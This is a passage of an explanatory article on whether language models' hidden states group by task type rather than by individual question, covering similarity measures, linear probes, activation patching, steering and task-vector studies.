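# Do language models' hidden states separate types of task but not individual questions?

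## What hidden states are and how their separation is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Between reading the prompt and making a prediction, the network computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Each list usually has thousands of entries and marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers can measure how close the points for different prompts are. Several studies have found that prompts group by the kind of operation they call for, such as addition or translation, and that two different additions lie close together.

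The finding bears on the larger claim that a model represents the particular problem it is solving. If the hidden states for "17 + 25" and "17 + 26" had been identical, the claim would be doubtful, at least for the point in the network where they were measured. But hidden states can be close together and still be distinct, and two results can seem to conflict only because one researcher measured distance and another measured something else.

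### A prompt becomes a grid of vectors

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, and the cuts can fall in odd places. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a description of a browser tool for looking inside models, mention that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up a starting vector for each token and sends all of these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation known as attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position by itself. Both add their output to the vector already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing models from the inside, write the update in a form that comes to this, leaving out some rescaling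 steps:

h(l + 1, t) = h(l, t) + attention(l, t) + feed-forward(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and token position t. A ten-token question in a 32-layer model has 320 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors, so "the hidden state of a question" is only defined once a layer and a position are chosen.

Attention lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions, but not on later ones. Take the prompts "17 + 25 =" and "17 + 26 =", and suppose the model keeps each number as one token. The hidden states at "17" and "+" are the same for both prompts in every layer, because the prompts don't differ until the second number. That difference can reach the equals sign only through attention. The equals sign is the final prompt position, the last token before the model starts to answer. Many studies read the hidden state at the final prompt position because no earlier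 position has access to the whole question.

"17 + 25" and "17 + 26" are two questions of one task type, adding two numbers. "Translate 'cat' into French" belongs to another task type. "What is 17 plus 25?" counts as the same question as "17 + 25". Researchers choose where one task type ends and the next begins. They could treat all arithmetic as one type or separate the sums that need a carry, and every measure that compares groups depends on that choice.

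### Four meanings of "separate"

Two hidden states are distinct if they differ in any entry, even if only in the tenth decimal place. Whether a transformer can ever give two questions the same hidden state is partly a matter for mathematical proof.

Two hidden states are distant if they lie far apart relative to some scale. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case of states that are distinct without being distant. It examines Mamba, a language model that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets, produced final summaries with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. In the two vectors that the paper compares, the first entries differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. When the researchers instead averaged the model's outputs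 over all the tokens of each sentence, the average similarity dropped to 0.453. The model had therefore kept the ten topics apart, but hardly at all in its final summaries.

Hidden states are decodable if a simple classifier, given only the states, can identify which question each one came from. The model uses the differences between the states if removing those differences would change its output.

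In most cases, one of these conditions does not imply another. A difference that the model uses must make the states distinct, since identical states lead to identical further computation, but the states need not be far apart. States that a classifier can tell apart may also be close together, and the model may not use the difference that the classifier detects.

### Measures of distance

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

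cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

Unrelated prompts often have a cosine well above 0, because the states of a layer tend to share a large common component. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia. A cosine of 0.8 between two additions would therefore be unusually high in Llama but about average for any two prompts in Pythia. Subtracting the average state first removes most of this baseline similarity. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in a small Pythia model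 from 0.362 to 0.002.

A few entries with very large values can also outweigh the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them rogue dimensions and finds that they respond strongly to things like a full stop or the first position in the text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed the most dominant direction from nine affected text encoders, which raised cosine's mean rank-correlation score from 0.324 to 0.364. The gain was modest, but removing other directions did not bring the same benefit.

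The between-group share of variance asks how much of the total spread comes from differences between group averages:

share = Σₖ nₖ ‖mₖ − m‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − m‖²

Here hᵢ is the state of prompt i, m is the average of all states, and mₖ is the average of group k, which has nₖ members. A share of 1 would mean that every state equals its group's average. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared), and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies it to the probabilities that models assign to correct answers.

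The share is based on treating the hidden state as a sum. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) write this sum as an overall average, plus a part for the task, plus a part for the current token. The task part, or task vector, is the average state for that task minus the overall average. They tested this on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, such as rolls of loaded dice, where the experimenter knows the true task behind each sequence. The sum fitted well in these cases but poorly when they hid a long string of balanced brackets in the sequence, so its fit needs to be checked in each case.

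Some researchers prefer a ratio that compares the scatter within groups with the distance between them. *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the variance within tasks by the squared distance between task averages, so a low value means tight, well-spaced groups. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) instead divides the distance between group centres by the scatter, so a high value indicates better separation.

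The silhouette score works state by state. For state i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and bᵢ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

A state scores close to 1 if it lies deep inside a compact group, near 0 where groups overlap, and below 0 if it is closer to another group than to its own. Researchers usually report the average score.

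A silhouette score depends on how the hidden states are labelled as well as on the states themselves. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each of which placed one of 100 "facts" (a pair of tokens) inside one of ten templates. They then scored the same hidden states twice, once labelled by fact and once by template. The fact labels scored higher at every layer. When each fact appeared in more templates during training, the template score fell towards zero or below, while the fact score held steady. These states therefore separated more by individual item than by format, the reverse of grouping by task type. But Behnia and colleagues measured the states at the fact's own token, where one would expect the fact to be strongly represented, so states at the end of a prompt may not show the same pattern.

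Nearest-neighbour retrieval doesn't use averages. It finds the closest other state to each state in the collection and counts how often the two come from the same question in different words. Rana uses a related method that finds the closest group centre instead of the closest single state. Before measuring distances, he keeps the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescales each to the same variance (whitening), because otherwise a few outsized dimensions would determine every comparison.

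### Reading out and intervening

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The researcher trains only the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe then predicts well on hidden states it was not trained on, the property is decodable.

A probe has to be tested on new states because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear rule can almost always split a few hundred points into any two sets, including sets drawn at random. A probe for individual questions therefore has to be trained on some wordings of a question and tested on others. Rana's 2,256 factual questions include several about the same person or town. Because these are near copies of each other, he kept all questions about one subject in either the training set or the test set. He also scrambled the answers as a control.

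Even a valid probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B contributed to a probe's output and which contributed to the model's own prediction. Deleting the features that only the probe relied on changed the model's top prediction in 0% of cases. Deleting those that only the prediction relied on changed it in 100%, while the probe's score barely changed. The second set of features was on average about twice as large, which can hardly explain a difference of that size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. Removing features chosen for both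 their alignment with the probe's weights and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for alignment alone.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing the state and observing the output. Activation patching does this by replacing a hidden state from one run with one from another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the difference between the two states was enough to change the answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) likewise uses probes to test what information is present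 and patching to test what plays a causal role.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state, with a strength α:

h → h + α v

Often v is the difference between two group averages. Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted their states from the centre of the wrong answer's group to the centre of the right answer's group. At 90% of the network's depth, the shift corrected between 83% and 97% of the errors in the four models he tried, against 2% to 4% for a random shift of the same length. Rana concedes that a shift this late might write the answer into the output more or less directly. Shifts made before the answer became clearly readable corrected at most 1% of the errors, even though one layer before that point his nearest-centre method already identified the answer in 28% to 35% of cases, against 6% to 8% with scrambled answers. Rana suggests, but did not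 test, that the main signal arrives later and overwrites the change. He also grouped together all questions with the same answer, so his results don't show whether two questions that are both answered "Argentina" remain distinguishable.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, x and y. Every question in task A has x = 10, and every question in task B has x = −10. Each task has two questions, one at y = 1 and one at y = −1. Rewording a question doesn't change x but adds random noise to y, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

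The tasks contribute 10² = 100 to the variance, the questions contribute 1² = 1, and the rewording contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The task share is 100 / 101.01, or 99.0%. The two questions of task A lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is (100 − 1) / 101, or 0.98. Those two figures alone could suggest that the hidden states contain almost no information about which question the model was given.

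A probe can still tell the two questions apart. It needs only the sign of y, and a rewording would have to move a state by ten standard deviations to change that sign. Subtracting the task average turns the two questions into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. This cosine isn't evidence of separation by itself, because two points always lie on opposite sides of their own average, however small the gap between them. Whether the gap is meaningful depends on how large it is relative to the noise.

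Now raise the noise to 2. The task share falls only to 100 / 105, or 95.2%. For two bell-shaped clouds of points with equal spread, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, give the chance that a point falls on the wrong side of the midline as

error = Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Δ is the distance between the centres, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and σ = 2 the error is Φ(−0.5), about 31%, so no probe can name the question correctly more than about 69% of the time. The task remains perfectly readable from x. Even if the same noise struck x as well, a probe would mistake the task only about three times in ten million.

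| Measure | Noise 0.1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from task | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Share from question within task | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| Share from wording | 0.01% | 3.8% |
| Silhouette, grouped by task | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Silhouette, grouped by question | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Best accuracy on task | 100% | 100% |
| Best accuracy on question within task | almost 100% | 69% |

(The silhouette scores assume many wordings of each question.) The task share is higher in the case where the questions are clearly separated, and the questions' own share is about 1% in both cases. Neither share reflects the drop from near-certainty to 69%, which depends on how the gap between the questions compares with the noise along the same direction. An overall share combines that direction with all the others. However high the task share is in a real model, it therefore doesn't by itself show whether the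 model confuses its questions.

Real hidden states have far more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for this to happen. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave several models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits. Linear probes could identify the trait from about a fifth of the way through the network to the end. Over the later layers, however, the silhouette score tended to fall and the five groups became less distinct in two-dimensional plots. We would expect this if other kinds of variation grew while the directions that mark the trait still separated the groups, although 60 statements is a small sample.

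Researchers have found the same limits in other settings. Zhu and colleagues, who studied posts from 28 Reddit communities, warn that a model can separate the communities well without arranging them by the symptoms experts would use. Some models feed vectors, called latent reasoning tokens, back into themselves in place of written reasoning steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) split the variance of these tokens into parts attributed to the step and the problem, plus a remainder. It found no pattern that held across its tasks and models, and concluded that such a split is uninformative by itself.

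### Layer, position and averaging

The result can change abruptly from one layer to the next, so two studies of the same model could report quite different results if they read hidden states from adjacent layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Rana's nearest-centre method identified the model's answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15.

How tightly states group by task also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues gave models series of worked examples, such as letters paired with the next letter of the alphabet, and found that the states drew together by task through the early layers and spread out again in the later ones. Untrained models with random weights showed no such pattern. In the letter tasks, however, the final query was always the same and only the worked examples before it changed. The tight groups in the middle layers therefore show that different sets of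 examples lead to similar states, but these tasks did not test the effect of changing the question.

The best layer to use depends on the task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. Measuring only the final layer may miss distinctions that are easier to find in a middle layer.

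Position and depth interact, as an experiment on arithmetic shows. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs for sums such as A + B + C. Through roughly the first half of the network, they replaced the state at each position with its average over many other sums that had the same token in that place. The final token is the same in every prompt, so its state became the average for the task and held no information about the particular numbers. They then let the final position draw on the other positions only in layers 15 and 16. The modified model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right.

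In that version of the model, the hidden state at the final position in layer 10 would contain only the task. The numbers would still be at their own tokens, a few positions earlier. The full model may well move some of them to the final position sooner, since the experiment shows only that it does not have to. Still, if different questions had identical states at the final position in an early layer, that would be no evidence that the model had lost the information specific to each question.

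The hidden state of a text's first token reflects no context, because nothing comes before it. *All Bark and No Bite* found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the states of first tokens from different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions.

Many researchers avoid picking a position by averaging the states of all tokens in the prompt. This brings in the tokens where the question's content sits, at the price of a new distortion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each token's state as a shared vector plus independent noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves the shared vector intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. For two texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is then roughly

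cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

where c compares the size of the noise with the size of the shared vector. With c = 1, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, and the averages of two 25-token texts have a cosine of 0.96, although the texts have no more in common than the tokens had. If the translation prompts in a study run longer than the additions, they will look more alike for that reason alone.

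Averaging also dilutes what is particular to a question. If two prompts of 20 tokens had different states at only one position, the difference between their averages would be a twentieth of the difference at that position. Putting a longer instruction before every question, with the same wording each time, would shrink this difference further.

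## How hidden states come to group by task

A language model is trained to predict the next token, without task labels, so any grouping by task is a by-product. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, followed this process in a six-layer transformer trained from scratch on 50 invented tasks. Each task assigned an output symbol to each of a short list of input symbols, and had about 152 instructions generated from random grammar rules. A prompt consisted of an instruction and one input symbol. Because many tasks shared their inputs, the model had to infer the task from the instruction to produce the right output.

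Wu and Varshney took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, called the input symbol, and clustered them with k-means, which groups points without using labels. The clusters matched the tasks more closely as training went on, until the match levelled off at a high value. The match was generally better in higher layers, and it held for instructions that were not in the training data. The model got almost no answers right for the first few passes through the data, and then its accuracy rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney hypothesize that the model learned to tell the tasks apart before it learned to solve them.

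Instructions for one task might have grouped together only because they looked alike. To rule this out, the researchers changed one word in some of the training instructions and assigned the altered copies to a new task, with the same inputs but different outputs. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and Varshney (2024) report that late-training clusters of a set containing both the originals and the altered copies had an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the altered copies were therefore in different clusters from their originals.

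Within the task clusters, states also grouped by the grammar rule behind the instruction, and by the combination of grammar rule and input-output pair. That combination is the closest thing to an individual question in this artificial setting.

### Clusters in pretrained models

Wu and Varshney repeated the analysis on five open language models with 16 real tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. They had ChatGPT reword each task description 50 times and combined the rewordings with ten word pairs per task. The table gives F1 scores for three ways of labelling the same hidden states.

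| Model | Broad category (knowledge, linguistic, translation) | Task description | Task description and word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.959 | 0.571 | 0.940 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.953 | 0.546 | 0.936 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.917 | 0.563 | 0.932 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.887 | 0.652 | 0.465 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.907 | 0.471 | 0.170 |

The labels in the last column come closest to individual questions, since each covers many wordings of one instruction applied to the same word. In the LLaMA models, these labels matched the clusters about as well as the three broad categories did, so the states grouped by both kind of task and question. Labels for a single operation, such as translating from French, fall between those two levels and matched the clusters much less closely.

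Like Behnia and colleagues, Wu and Varshney read the state at the question's own word, which favours grouping by question. The GPT-J models didn't separate the questions well even at that word. The choice of layer may partly explain this, because Wu and Varshney report each model at the layer where the broad categories clustered best.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used hidden states at the final prompt position instead. They clustered the states for 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the subjects. The index is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In Llama-3-8B it stayed below 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question, but reached 0.82 when five solved questions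 from the same subject came first. With those examples, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 each drew more than 80% of their members from one subject.

Those five solved questions probably explain much of the increase. MMLU supplies five per subject to use as examples, so every question in a subject came after the same text, and shared text makes hidden states more similar whatever the question is. The grouping also weakened with depth, as the number of clusters dropped from 60–70 to 10–20 in the second half of the network. In models fine-tuned on such questions, the late clusters matched the letter of the answer.

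### Different tasks, different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came across task clusters while studying whether hidden states can be used to detect wrong answers. They trained a linear probe for correctness on each of seven datasets, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic, and tested it on the other six. Most probes failed to transfer. In their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the weight vectors of most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both collections of general-knowledge questions, were an exception. Their cosine was above 0.7, and each transferred well to the other's dataset.

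When the researchers plotted the states in two dimensions, most datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. They used t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. They also read the states at the end of the model's answer, so the clusters partly reflect what the model had written.

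"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosines below 0.5. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found lower cosines between correctness directions in five models and three tasks, with none above 0.31 and most within 0.17 of zero.

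The same pattern appears across many models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, looked for the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers in each of 50 models, on three benchmarks. Their similarity measure doesn't depend on a model's own coordinates, so it can compare models with different architectures. For one benchmark, the directions in different models had a similarity of up to 0.87, against about 0.001 for random directions. Directions for different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, although those for benchmarks with similar demands partly overlapped.

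A correctness probe separates questions the model got right from questions it got wrong within the same dataset. These results therefore suggest that tasks differ both in where their hidden states lie and in the directions along which their questions vary. A probe trained on one task can miss information about another task's questions even when the hidden states contain it.

Datasets also differ in format and wording, which could make hidden states cluster even if the model doesn't represent the task. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), classifiers distinguished knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks almost as well using the prompt text alone (F1 up to 0.77) as using hidden states (0.78 to 0.81).

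### Clusters of computation

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the answer for each prompt. They clustered these estimates rather than hidden states. A circuit is a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, and researchers usually look for one circuit per task. Rai and colleagues wanted to know whether all prompts of a task use the same circuit.

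The first experiment mixed prompts from two tasks in GPT-2: naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and continuing a repeated sequence. Clustering without task labels gave seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The four recipient clusters also partly followed the variants of that task: one matched sentences with two people, one matched those with three, and two matched those with letters in place of names. The sequence clusters mixed the variants of their task. Two other mixtures of tasks also separated cleanly by task.

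Clustering separated variants of a single task less reliably. The researchers tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether the circuit for one variant also worked on the other. It did in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on first-item questions, where 1 matches the full model, but only 0.27 on eighth-item questions. Clustering kept the variants largely apart in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than a random split.

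This is only indirect evidence about hidden states, because prompts with similar contribution patterns may not have nearby hidden states. But it suggests that a model may process the first and eighth items of a list differently, even though both belong to the same task type in a dataset.

### How information about the task reaches the last token

Researchers have studied the mechanism mainly with few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model has to infer that the rule is to name each item's colour, then apply it to corn. Learning a rule from the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

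In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested whether models carry out these two steps separately (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*). They ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and copied the hidden state at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the copy. Since the second run included no examples, any information about the rule had to come from the inserted vector, which they called a task vector.

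Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The researchers also gave the model examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

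Hendel and colleagues also made 50 task vectors for each task, using different examples and dummy questions each time. The vectors formed one cluster per task and were closer to vectors for the same task than to vectors for other tasks. This is direct evidence that hidden states group by task at the final prompt position, in a layer where the state affects what the model does.

Attention carries the information to the arrow. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head brings its own selection of information from other positions. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads responsible. They first recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. Then they gave the model prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, which hid the rule, and replaced one head's output at a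 time with its recorded average. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more probable.

In GPT-J they kept the ten best of the model's 448 heads. These heads sat mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for task t:

v(t) = Σ ā(j, t), summed over the chosen heads j

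where ā(j, t) is the average output of head j on prompts of task t. On six tasks, adding this vector to the hidden state raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average hidden state of the same layer instead raised it only to 9.5%, so selecting the heads isolates the task much better than averaging everything at that position. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers have to complete.

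Two later papers describe what such a vector consists of. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt and works like a single representative example. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) equates function vectors with the difference between certain attention heads' behaviour on a task and their average behaviour.

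Hidden states can group by task without being able to make the model perform that task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models examples in the form "Q: sad A: happy" and compared the hidden states at tokens that are the same in every example. In a middle layer of the largest model, linear probes identified which of eleven tasks the prompt contained with 94% to 100% accuracy at all of these tokens, though differences in vocabulary between the tasks may explain some of this accuracy. For most tasks, only the state at the last colon, just before the answer, made the model perform the task when transferred to a new prompt.

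### When one vector is not enough

The early experiments used simple tasks, mostly with one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) assembled a more varied set of 3,096 tasks, such as rewriting sentences and sorting items into categories, and tested Llama-3-8B on them. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors from layer 15 of 32 worked best on average, but how well they worked varied greatly. With a task vector, the model correctly classified "World Cup football results" as sports, but when the task was to label each word's part of speech, it just repeated the sentence. Another language model graded the answers higher on format than on correctness. The vectors seem to have often conveyed what kind of answer to give, but not enough information to get it right.

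Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks use a series of vectors. They had the model turn descriptions of cars into structured records with a colour, a city and a model name. Inserting a single vector at the start of the answer made almost no difference. They then inserted a separate hidden state for each part of the record, taken from the matching place in a solved example. This raised the average probability of the correct colour from 0.02 to 0.61 and of the correct city from 0.54 to 0.93.

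In one case, the researchers took the state from the colon before "green" in the solved example and inserted it into the record for a red car. The model wrote "red". The inserted state only made the model supply a colour, and the model took the colour itself from the new description.

Li and colleagues found a similar division in prompts that asked for several operations in a row, such as an antonym followed by a translation. The vector at the last colon supported the first operation but not the later ones. On three of their 14 simple tasks, two of which required counting, adding examples to the prompt improved the model's performance but did not make the vectors work better. The evidence for clusters of task vectors is therefore strongest for short tasks that a model can complete in one step.

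### Instructions and worked examples

A user can also state a task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied the function-vector method to both instructions and examples, and found little overlap in the heads that the two kinds of prompt use. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind, 7 were shared in two Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in two Llama-3.1-8B models. This suggests that not every prompt for a task leads to the same internal representation.

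Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, perhaps because they contain different information about the task. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may just come from making a larger change.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more in common between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. They translated each attention head's output into the words it makes most likely and looked for heads whose words describe the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced forms of "cities". It did the same when the prompt gave examples of capitals instead, and it produced "companies" when the question was which company makes a product. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for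 instructions and examples.

The two studies selected heads differently, so their results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer and kept the top 20. Yang and colleagues used a lenient test, keeping any head that had at least one task word among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts. To check that these heads matter, they inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that didn't state the task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects.

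Yang and colleagues also found that these heads responded more strongly to prompts that the model answered correctly. Two wordings of one question can therefore produce the same task signal at different strengths. Some of the spread within a task cluster may come from these differences in strength rather than from what the questions are about.

### How much variance task and current token explain

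The highest figures for the influence of the task come from the small transformers that Yan and colleagues used to test their description of a hidden state as the sum of a task part and a token part. Besides the loaded dice, they used Markov chains (in which each symbol depends only on the previous one and the chain's hidden rule) and the inputs and outputs of linear equations. They measured how much of the variance in hidden states at the end of a long sequence was left unexplained by the task and the current token.

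The unexplained variance was small, at 0.4% to 2.5% for dice, 0.5% to 7.1% for Markov chains and 4.0% to 8.4% for linear equations, depending on the layer. It was larger earlier in the sequence, when the model had less evidence about the task. The effects of task and token were not always additive. In the last two layers of the Markov model, 42% and 51% of the explained variance came from the token having a different effect in each task.

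In a Markov chain, the current symbol is in effect the question, because the model has to predict what follows it under the chain's rule. The earlier symbols only help to identify the rule, and the model can discard them once it has done so. These figures therefore don't show that the models ignored the individual question. Arithmetic prompts that end in an equals sign are different because they all have the same current token, so everything about the particular numbers would fall into the remainder.

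The hidden bracket strings are a better comparison because their correct continuation depends on earlier details. When the model had to match a distant bracket, the task and the last few brackets explained almost none of the variance. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of it unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left about 3%. This small transformer therefore kept far more detail than a summary of its task.

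Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as antonyms and translation. With more examples, the states moved towards the task vector of the right task, most clearly in the middle layers, though Gemma-3-4B was an exception. This agrees with the results from the small models. But the researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models, and the remainders of 0.4% to 8.4% come from the small models alone.

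### What a task vector leaves out

A function vector contains little about any single question because it is an average over many prompts. Averaging over n prompts shrinks whatever is particular to each one by a factor of about √n. Davidson and colleagues, who follow the settings of Todd and colleagues, average over 100 prompts, so about a tenth of the prompt-specific information remains.

Hendel and colleagues took their vector from a single prompt, without averaging. That prompt asked about a plum, so the vector may well have contained information about plums. If that information had decided the answer, the model would have given the colour of a plum when asked about corn. A vector that works for every question of a task therefore can't contain anything that determines the answer to one of them. The model has to get "corn" from that word's own token in the prompt, through attention in later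 layers.

This argument applies to the layer the researchers chose because the exchange worked best there. The model computes its next token from the last layer's state at the final position, so if they had copied that state instead, the model would have answered the question about the plum. Somewhere between the middle layer and the last one, the state at the arrow must gain enough information about the question to determine the answer.

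Yang and colleagues identified some heads whose output corresponds to the task, and others whose output corresponds to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo" for a question about the capital of Japan. All heads at a given position add their outputs to the same hidden state, which can therefore contain both the task and the answer. A researcher who extracts only the task heads, or who averages over questions about many countries, will find the task but not the answer.

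Replacing a state can also destroy information that the model was using. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why task vectors failed in their counting tasks, because the inserted vector overwrites any information about the input list that earlier layers had computed at that position. They suggest that adding a vector to the existing state, as Todd and colleagues do, might work better for such tasks.

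## Whether the grouping reflects the task or its format and topic

Researchers who compare types of task usually take each type from a different dataset, and datasets differ in more than the task. Arithmetic questions are short and full of digits, while reading-comprehension questions come with a long passage. Because of this confound, a probe that separates the two may be detecting digits or length, even if the model represents neither task. Questions within one dataset also look more alike because they share a layout and often a topic.

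Task vectors are some evidence that the grouping reflects the task, because inserting one changes which task the model performs. But this only shows that a hidden state contains the task. The clusters that researchers see in ordinary prompts could still come mostly from format and topic.

### Three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a case where the type of reasoning is completely confounded with the dataset. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 250 questions for each of three types of reasoning. The questions on deduction, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems based on reading passages. Those on induction, or generalising from observed cases, came from the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Those on abduction, or finding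 the best explanation, came from αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. Questions from the other two datasets have four options each.

All 750 prompts had the same instructions and ended in the same words. At the final prompt position, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with near-chance accuracy in the early layers and 100% accuracy at layer 32. The low early accuracy may only mean that little information from the question had reached the last token yet. At layer 32, the three groups formed clearly separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

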